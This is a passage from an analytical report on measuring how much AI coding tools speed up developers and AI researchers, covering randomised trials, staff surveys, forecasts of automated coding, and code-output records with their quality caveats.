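The cut in pay adds to this effect, because a developer who is reluctant to work without AI is more likely to do it for $150 an hour than for $50. Some of the extra refusals may also have been due to the lower pay rather than to better tools.

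Some developers accepted tasks but didn't finish them after a coin flip assigned those tasks to be done without AI. One developer finished none of these tasks. This is worse than holding tasks back before the coin flip, which changes which work the result describes but keeps the comparison fair for the remaining tasks. When developers drop tasks after the flip, the two groups are no longer alike. If they drop the longest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI are unusually quick, which again makes AI look less helpful.

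Running several agents at once makes developers' reported hours unreliable. Suppose two tasks would take two hours each by hand, and a developer with agents finishes both in 2.5 hours by switching between them. The true uplift is 4/2.5, or 1.6x. If the developer reports 2.5 hours for each task, the total is five hours, and the measured uplift is 4/5, or 0.8x, so AI appears to have slowed the work. A developer who forgets to count short interruptions to check on an agent reports too few hours, which overstates the uplift.

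Developers told METR that code quality and the amount of documentation and testing depended on whether they had used AI. Comparing hours understates the gain from AI if it led them to write more tests, and overstates it if it left them with worse code. Some also said they now chose kinds of work that AI is good at. The saving in hours on such work tends to be larger than the gain in value, for the same reason that new-task uplift is an upper limit.

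METR considered the two kinds of refusal the most serious problem and called its estimate a likely lower bound. That description of the estimate seems right on balance, although worse code or uncounted attention could make the estimate too high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

### Which basket each trial used

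Fewer than half of the developers in the early 2025 trial had used Cursor before, and many of their tasks were bugs and requests that had been waiting since before the trial. These tasks are close to what the developers would have done without AI, so 0.84x is roughly the uplift on old tasks, and only for short programming jobs. The uplift could fall below 1 even though developers were free to ignore the tools, because they misjudged the tools or found working with them less tiring.

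The mix of tasks in the August trial lies somewhere between the old tasks and the new. Its developers were used to working with agents, but they knew that random assignment would rule out AI for about half of the tasks they listed. METR's imaginary engineer takes five hours to do a pull request without AI and one hour with it, so a pull request in a trial would take three hours on average. An engineer who still divided the day evenly between documents and pull requests would list four documents and 1.33 pull requests. That work takes 10.67 hours without AI and 5.33 with it, so the trial would report a 2x speedup. The old tasks give 1.67x, the new tasks give 3x, and the value uplift is 2.24x. The trial's figure falls between the two limits, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the value uplift. It moves towards 1.67x if the engineer dreads doing pull requests by hand and lists fewer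 of them.

The trials also weight tasks differently from old-task and new-task uplift. Both kinds of uplift add up hours, so a long task counts for more than a short one. The early-2025 estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which counts every task equally. Suppose AI cuts a ten-minute task to five minutes and does nothing for a two-hour task. Adding up the hours gives a speedup of 130/125, or 1.04x, while averaging the logarithms of the two speedups and converting back gives √2, or 1.41x.

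The tools almost certainly improved between the two trials, but the results can't show by how much. The 16 developers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI, and the ten of them who returned for the second took 18% less time. Dividing 1.19 by 0.82 would make the newer tools 1.45 times as good, but sampling error alone puts that ratio anywhere between about 1.05 and 2, and the ten who returned may already have differed from the other six. A change in the mix of tasks could also produce the same ratio without any change in the tools. If AI halves the time for some tasks and adds 40% to the time for others, the result moves from +19% to −18% when the tasks that AI speeds up rise from 23% to 64% of the hours. That probably isn't what happened, because developers held back the tasks that suited AI best.

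### Other ways to run the comparison

METR could give everyone a fixed task, so that participants can't keep their interesting tasks out of the experiment. The measured speedup would then depend largely on which task the experimenter chose. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with set tasks, which found speedups of 56% and 21%. In the one that found 56%, developers built a basic web server, a job that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. A fixed task also becomes less representative as the work changes, and people in the comparison group still have to work without AI.

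**Randomising people instead of tasks** would let each person choose their own work and do all of it either with AI or without. This design comes closest to measuring value uplift because people can change their mix of tasks, but someone then has to compare the worth of different work. METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, and the results would be noisier because developers differ so much from one another. If the logarithm of their output has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fairly fast developer does about 1.6 times as much as an average one. With eight people in each group, the margin of error would then be a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 people in each group.

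Short, intensive trials at higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI, perhaps for a week. But participants could put off the work they didn't want to do by hand until the week was over. They may also be out of practice at working without AI. One developer in the August trial compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If participants are slower because they are out of practice, the trial could overstate what they gain from AI.

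The remaining option is to let everyone use AI and **estimate the unaided time**. For tasks done without AI in the early-2025 trial, developers' forecasts correlated at 0.59 with the actual times. That is good enough to tell long tasks from short ones, but the forecast for any single task can be far off. METR's *Notas de investigación*, an index of its research notes, lists a study by Amy Deng that tried this approach with 5,305 records of METR staff using Claude Code. The study's title describes the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain. This fits the theory, because tasks that people chose with AI available give a new-task uplift.

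### Comparing each model with the one before

A trial that compares two AI models avoids most of the refusals that arise when participants are asked to work without AI, because few people mind using a model that is a few months old for an afternoon. Two studies from November 2026 show what such a comparison can and can't measure.

METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script compared Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.6. The 1.8x speedup counts only active human time, up to eight hours per person. It excludes compute and any time an agent runs while its user is away, so it measures savings in human attention rather than in everything that goes into research. The speedup also depends on the target, which was the older model's eight-hour result. An easier target might have given a different ratio.

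The other comparison was possible because a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed the public pull requests of 297 developers who had been using Fable 5. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. When they had Fable 5, the 297 developers got 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests accepted within a week (interval −1.4 to +4.3), compared with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

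This is weak evidence about uplift, because over 90% of their pull requests were accepted anyway. In a sample of 2,019, the developer who wrote the pull request had also accepted it in 95% of cases. The number of pull requests is more informative, but Hua could compare it reliably only for ordinary model upgrades. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests accepted than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). A large immediate jump in the count is therefore unlikely, but developers with a better model may have taken on bigger changes or needed more than a week to learn what it could do.

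A better link would combine METR's coin flip with the real work that Hua observed. It could run like this:

1. When a new model comes out, researchers list the work they plan to do over the next two weeks and agree to use either that model or its predecessor for each task.
2. A coin flip assigns the model, and the software hides which one it is. No trial can hide whether someone has AI at all, but people may not recognise which of two similar models they are using.
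3. The software records which task has the person's attention at each moment, so nobody counts the same hour twice. Reviewers who don't know the model check the results, and the time needed to fix faults goes into the total.
4. A few months later, when people have adapted to the new model, they list their planned work again and repeat the trial with the same two models.

People make the list at a model's release with habits formed on its predecessor, so that list gives roughly an old-task uplift for the link, and the later list gives roughly a new-task uplift. Suppose the results are 1.3x and 1.5x for one new model and 1.4x and 1.7x for the next. Multiplying the links gives limits of 1.82x and 2.55x over both generations, with a Fisher figure of 2.15x. The coin flip still shifts both lists towards the middle, but only slightly, because neighbouring models differ much less than AI and no AI.

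A chain of trials like this keeps the basket of tasks up to date, but it would be expensive. Hua counts eight upgrades in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026, so a trial of each model would have barely a month before the next model arrived. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If task times vary as much as they did for the new recruits in the August trial, reliably detecting a 10% gain would take three or four times as many tasks as those recruits completed. Testing every third or fourth model would be more practical.

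The chain would also drift when people adapt slowly or save up tedious tasks for the next model. Repeating the trial after a few months reduces the error from slow adaptation but doesn't remove it. Biases that recur in every link do more harm than random errors because they don't cancel out. If people always hold back a few tasks that only the newest model can manage, and this makes each link 5% too low, a chain of ten links is 40% too low. Occasionally comparing models several generations apart would help to reveal such a bias, provided the company still offers the older model.

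That check works only for tasks that both models can help with. When the older model fails completely, the person has to finish by hand or give up, so for the newest work the experimenter is again comparing AI with no AI.

The chain still needs one trial with an unaided group, to connect its first model to work without AI. If the chain had begun with the tools of early 2025, the total uplift would be 0.84 × 2.15, or 1.8x, and the uncertainty in METR's early trial alone would give a range of 1.55x to 2.1x. The calculation also assumes that researchers at an AI company would have responded to those tools as 16 open-source developers did. A company needs the unaided baseline if it wants to know how much of its present output depends on AI, but not if it only wants to know whether AI helps its staff twice as much as it did in 2025. METR's experience suggests that each year fewer people will be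 willing to work without AI for such a trial.

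## Surveys of engineers and researchers

A company can ask its staff how much AI helps them without taking AI away from anyone. Surveys are cheap, cover every kind of work, and can be run inside laboratories whose best models aren't available to outsiders. But respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI and estimate the size of the difference.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR paid about 70% of the respondents, $200 each on average. Respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years but using AI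 agents for only seven months.

One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's tasks would take without AI. Three others asked about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
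- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answer on speed was 3x, while the medians on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 (from memory), 2x for March 2026, and 2.5x for March 2027 (a forecast).

The questions about months and fractions should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give the highest figures, because two people usually get less done than one person working twice as fast, but it found no clear sign of this. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated with each other. METR gave each respondent points for contradictions, such as reporting a gain in speed but a loss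 in value, and removed the ten people with the most points.

Consistent answers show that people have a settled opinion about AI, but that opinion may be wrong. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. They may have corrected for METR's earlier finding that developers misjudge how much AI helps them, or overcorrected for it, or they may do work that suits AI less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Low estimates of value are compatible with large time savings on individual tasks. METR (2026) examined records of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they used it for.

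METR examined the seven respondents who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or volume, not value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. These cases cast doubt on the highest answers, but those answers have little effect on the medians.

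The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If pay matched output exactly, a 29% loss would correspond to an uplift of 1/0.71, or 1.4x, the bottom of METR's range for value. METR considers this weak evidence. It had an AI model guess the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire wage. The answers also leave out what employers gain.

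### What people count when they answer

A survey question about speed measures old-task or new-task uplift, depending on which tasks respondents have in mind. To show how high new-task uplift can go, METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI helps with nothing else, the speedup on that week's work is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even though the website may be worth very little. METR was surprised that respondents' answers about speed and value didn't differ more.

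Before the ten-person example team had dashboards, it could truthfully answer a question about speed with either 1.6x or 2.5x. If asked about value, it could say that without AI, a month's work would have taken two months, the team would have produced half as much in the same month, or replacing the team would take more than 20 people.

METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys have their current tasks in mind, in which case the surveys would measure new-task uplift. The March 2026 poll seems worded to prevent this, and Anthropic describes the answers as covering "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". But a project is much broader than a task. The example team would have run its experiments with or without AI, and the dashboards are part of that project, so a team member could follow the instruction and still count the dashboards. Anthropic also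 concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such details, so METR's suspicion remains plausible.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published several surveys of its own staff, some of them in system cards, the documents it releases with new models:

| Date and model | Respondents | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude models of the time | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x on average, up from a remembered 1.2x a year earlier |
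| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, average above 3x |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Average 2.5x, ranging from 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median and geometric mean both about 4x |

The figures clearly rise, but they are not a consistent series because the respondents and the type of average change from one survey to the next. For example, if four people answer 1.5x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is 2.6x and the ordinary average is 3.4x.

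The August 2025 survey contains the best evidence that the work was changing. Anthropic (2025) reports that staff used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying the two suggests that about 16% of all their work was new. If new work also took 16% of their time, the formula for new tasks implies that it added 19% to the value of the staff's output with an elasticity of 2, but only 4% with an elasticity of 5. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product. It recruited about half of the respondents through posts on internal message channels, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer such posts.

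The 4x figure first appeared in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. The company found the figure plausible but later said that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower. According to the system card, Anthropic also followed up each early claim that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time it found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only favourable claims, which were the most likely to prove overstated. Still, staff who overrate a new model's largest achievements may also overrate its everyday help.

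Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the survey question or saying how long people spent answering it. He would prefer answers from staff who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if those staff don't represent the whole company. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost.

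Surveys can also bias answers downward. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, based mainly on the survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so all 16 staff could have put the chance at 45% and still chosen the most reassuring option.

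The framing may also have affected the answers. Anthropic began the survey by telling staff that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but the risk report counted that person as a "no". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR concluded that the survey gave "little evidence" about the level of risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because outsiders had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating research.

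For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff on similar questions. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. The error in these surveys can easily change from one to the next, because it depends on how the questions are framed and whether anyone follows up on the answers.

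### How far people misjudge their own speed

METR knows of only one study that both asked people how much AI had sped them up and measured the actual effect. In that study, METR's own early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had reduced the time their work took by about 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, an error of about 40 percentage points.

There are at least two ways to apply that error to a later survey. Someone who reports 4x believes that their work takes 25% as long as it would without AI. The first method adds 40 percentage points, which makes it 65%, an uplift of 1.54x and almost exactly Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic. The second method divides 4x by 1.5, because the developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and gives 2.7x. METR's median speed answer of 3x falls to 1.4x by the first method and 2x by the second.

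The error may also have shrunk since 2025. Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which no longer applies at Anthropic. Anthropic argues that its staff keep for themselves the kinds of work on which AI slowed the developers down. But in the experiment by Yu and colleagues on very short tasks, practice didn't improve people's judgement. Surveys generally report larger gains than field experiments, but METR notes that most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Part of the difference may be that AI got better.

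### Extrapolating the answers

Forecasters have used these surveys to predict when AI will take over coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, try to date the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

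months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a present coding uplift of 2x, a final uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, meaning the uplift minus one. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20x in May 2028. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026.

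The starting figure of 2x is a compromise between estimates of different quantities. Kokotajlo took 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considered Anthropic's 4x and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for all research labour. METR's survey offers other starting points, and the choice matters:

| Present uplift | Months to 20x if the gain doubles every 5 months | Approximate date |
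|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (lowest median for value) | 28 | December 2028 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate; highest median for value) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 3x (median for speed) | 16 | December 2027 |

Starting from speed instead of value can therefore bring the date forward by a year. The final uplift matters less, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Value is the better starting point because the definition of an Automated Coder depends on what a company would give up to keep AI, which makes the final 20x a measure of value. Starting from 3x in speed would mix two measures.

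The doubling time also comes from surveys. Lifland and colleagues put the coding uplift of Anthropic's staff at 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, they date it to when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

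These figures depend heavily on the first survey, because a modest increase can multiply a small starting gain. Starting from the 1.5x that Anthropic reported for August 2025 would lengthen the initial doubling time from two months to 2.7. Estimates of value from METR's respondents rose from 1.3x to 2x in a year, so the gain doubled every 6.9 months. At that rate, reaching 20x would take 29 months from 2x and 38 months from 1.4x. The respondents forecast even slower growth, to 2.5x in March 2027. If the gain instead doubled every five months, they would go from 2x to 6.3x over the same year.

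### Whether a steady bias cancels out

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend still holds unless this bias has grown significantly. That is correct if people always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If they report three times the true gain, reported uplifts of 1.25x and 4x correspond to true uplifts of 1.08x and 2x. The gain has still grown twelvefold, so its doubling time is unchanged, although the lower present uplift makes the forecast date later.

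Other kinds of constant error do change the trend. If people always report an uplift that is 20% too high, the reported 1.25x and 4x were really 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain grew 56-fold, much faster than the surveys suggest. If people always underestimate their time by 40 percentage points, as in METR's trial, the true figures were 0.83x, which is a slowdown, and 1.54x. The gain then has no doubling time, because it started below zero.

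A changing mix of tasks can make the error grow even when nobody misjudges anything. Suppose the engineer from METR's examples, who always divides the day evenly between documents and pull requests, accurately reports the speedup on current tasks. When AI makes pull requests 1.5 times as fast, the report is 1.25x and the value uplift is 1.22x. When AI makes them seven times as fast, the report is 4x and the value uplift is 2.65x. The two reports match the survey figures that Lifland and colleagues use. From the first report to the second, the engineer's reported gain over 1x goes from about 11% too high to 82% too high.

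Over those seven months, the reported gain doubles every 2.0 months and the gain in value every 2.4, which is a modest difference. The difference becomes much larger in a long extrapolation. When the engineer reports 20x, the value uplift is only 6.2x. A value uplift of 20x would require pull requests to be 400 times as fast as without AI. If the engineer first reports 2x and the reported gain doubles every five months, the report reaches 20x after 21 months, but the value uplift takes 38 months to reach 20x.

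Reported speedups can also grow when AI hasn't improved. Suppose METR's academic at first spends 5% of the week using AI to build websites that would take 30 times as long by hand, and later spends 10%. The speedup on the week's work rises from 2.45x to 3.9x, so the reported gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles from 1.45 to 2.9. The extra websites may add almost nothing to the academic's research.

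Repeated surveys could detect the effect of changing tasks if they asked the same people about value each time. METR wants to survey its respondents again, which would also show whether their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 matches what they report then. Anthropic could repeat its August 2025 question about work that would not have happened without Claude. If the share of such work is now well above 27%, some of the rise from 1.5x to 4x probably came from the change in tasks.

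## Records of code output and AI use

Surveys rely on people's impressions of how fast they work. A company's systems also record what its staff produce, including every line of code added to the shared code base, who approved it, and whether anyone later removed it. These records are easy to collect and cover everyone, but they count pieces of work, and what a piece contains has changed since AI began producing most of them.

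At Anthropic, the amount of code that each contributor merged per day (added to the shared code base) hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so one who produces eight times as much code doesn't do eight times as much research. Kwa calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if a line of code were as valuable now as before AI, then considered how wrong that assumption might be.

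### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that people divide their time as well as they can. Code output then rises by the coding speedup, β, multiplied by the change in the time people spend coding. That change depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the job. If M is the growth in code output and U is researcher uplift, the result is:

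M = β^ε × U^(1−ε)

The general formula for value uplift also ties U to β and ε. For each elasticity, therefore, only one coding speedup makes M equal to 8:

| Elasticity ε | Coding speedup β | Share of time spent coding with AI | Other work done, compared with before | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 1.7x | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 1x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 0.3x | 2.9x |

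The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is worth little without other work to go with it, so researchers spend less time coding and gain mostly by doing more of everything else. At an elasticity of 2, code can substitute for other work, so the extra code is worth more, but researchers give up two thirds of their other work to produce it.

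The amount of code is more useful to know here than the speedup. If we knew only that AI made coding eight times as fast, the uplift could be from 2.2x to 4.5x over the same range of elasticities. The amount of code also reflects how people chose to spend their time, and so how much they thought extra code was worth.

The figure of 8 also rules out strict complements, where code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the hours they spend on other work, so they could use only twice as much code. At an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of the week. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

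The close agreement between the rows is partly luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is near 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. If code output rose to 32 times its old level, the same calculation would give an uplift of 3.6x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9.0x at an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less informative if output keeps growing.

The assumed share of researchers' time that coding took before AI matters much more than the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, eight times as much code means an uplift of 2x if that share was a third, 2.8x if it was half, and 4x if it was two thirds. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

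### When a line of code is no longer the same product

Counting lines of code is like measuring a car industry's output by the number of cars, which works only while the average car stays the same. If half the time is spent on coding and the elasticity is 1, uplift is the square root of the growth in useful code, so it is below 2x if useful code has grown less than fourfold. Anthropic's count would have to overstate that growth by a factor of only two for uplift to fall to 2x.

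AI may write **longer code for the same function**. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would cut Anthropic's increase from 8x to 4.4x and the uplift to about 2.1x. The top of the interval would give an uplift of 1.8x. These developers used much older models, so the ratio may differ now. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that changes on GitHub are larger when a coding agent wrote or co-wrote them, but the larger changes may also do more.

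Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two of the growth in output. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then. Output has since grown another 3.2-fold. Even if all of the earlier increase came from wordier code, the later growth alone would imply an uplift of 1.8x. The argument is weaker if people have stopped reading the code, since nobody would notice it getting longer.

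Some of the extra code may be **barely useful**. Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If half of the new output were worth a tenth as much per line as ordinary code, eight times as many lines would be worth 4.4 times as much, and the uplift would again be 2.1x. Kwa suggests that such code is worth at least 4% as much per line as ordinary code. Few people produce it more than 25 times as fast as they write code by hand, so if it were worth less, they would probably write ordinary code by hand instead.

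New code that takes little effort to produce can also be very valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Counting lines of code gives these fixes no more weight per line than the unnecessary statistical check.

AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where a mistake would do serious damage. In Kwa's model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each took half of coding time before AI, then eight times as much code implies writing low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5x. The range of 2.33x to 2.66x given earlier covers other ways of dividing the time. Kwa's weights for the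 two kinds of code don't quite match the assumption that people divided their coding time efficiently before AI, but weights that do match it give a similar range of 2.4x to 2.8x.

**Poor use of time** could do more damage. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers enjoy working with agents so much that they spend 80% of the week coding instead of 50%. They produce eight times as much code but do only 0.4 times as much of everything else. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.8x. It would have been 2.2x if they had kept their old division of time. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

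It is also unclear whose work the figure reflects. The figure is total code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so a few prolific people can raise it, and salespeople who try coding can lower it. It also covers the whole company. If the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research, they would be weak evidence about the speed of research.

Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably over 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate, and higher if AI also helps with other work. A speedup of 1.3x on everything but coding would raise the simple estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR who worked on the early-2025 trial, agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code has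 grown only about 2.5-fold, which would put the uplift at 1.6x.

Rush's objection is strong because the errors multiply. Neither of his corrections alone would bring the uplift below 2x, but the two together would, and both are within the range people have seen. Anthropic's code records are good evidence that coding agents have substantially raised its researchers' output, but they can't show whether the factor is nearer 1.6x or 2.8x.

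A quality adjustment could narrow this range if Anthropic used its own data. To measure wordiness, the company could take samples of old and new code and have an AI cut each to the shortest version that passes the same tests. It could then check how much of the code is still in use six months later, and subtract the hours people spend fixing its faults. The value of the remaining code is the hardest to measure, because nobody buys internal code and so it has no price to put into a hedonic equation. Instead, researchers who don't know when each piece was written could say how many hours of their own work they would give up to have it. For programs that nobody would have written before AI, that number would be the reservation price.

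### From code to finished software

Wordy code affects the number of pull requests less than the number of lines, since each pull request is meant to be one complete change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

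To estimate AI's contribution to the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with use until it reached about 1.5x. Users and non-users shared the rest of the increase. Some of that may also have been due to AI, such as automated reviewers that handled everyone's code, so AI's total effect could be anywhere from 1.5x to 2.09x. The company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. In code repositories created before 2022, the average gain from adopting AI was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 44% in newer ones.

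A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers merely gamed the target, although longer AI-written code would also make pull requests bigger. He and colleagues stress that none of the checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

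The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring about quality, but somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI took over much of the reviewing.

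Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes mainly from people who produce very many pull requests. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

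Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains from lines of code through to finished software. They used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of adopting all three:

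| What the study counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The drop in growth at the release stage is smaller than it looks, because agents that work alone can't publish releases and so add nothing to the release count. Excluding these agents, the increase is 1.8x for pull requests and 1.4x for projects.

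Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide what to publish, so a large increase in code at one stage produces a smaller gain at the next. Wordy code probably inflates the number of lines, but it can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Autocomplete shows the same decline, even though developers approve each suggestion.

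If Anthropic's gains shrank in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, eight times as many lines would correspond to about twice as many pull requests and 1.2 times as many releases. This comparison is rough because most research code never becomes a public release. The releases may also have improved. A release with twice as many features still counts as one, so the number of releases may understate the gain, while the number of lines overstates it. Lines, pull requests and releases therefore each need their own quality adjustment.

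Usage figures are a partial check on whether the new software is better. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are mostly poor, or users take longer than three months to find the good ones. Flat downloads also don't imply that research progress is flat, because people have limited time for apps, whereas a laboratory can use a better training method immediately.

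Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5. At 0.25, Kwa's equation would require Anthropic's staff to code about 270 times as fast as before and spend only 1.5% of their time on it. The two figures may conflict because they describe different things. Writing code can't replace reviewing it, but a researcher may be able to run more experiments instead of thinking harder about which to run. Alternatively, Anthropic's staff may now write more code than is useful, in which case the amount of code is no longer a guide to its value. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it to autocomplete. It underpredicts the effect of agents on pull requests, apparently because agents also help with later stages.

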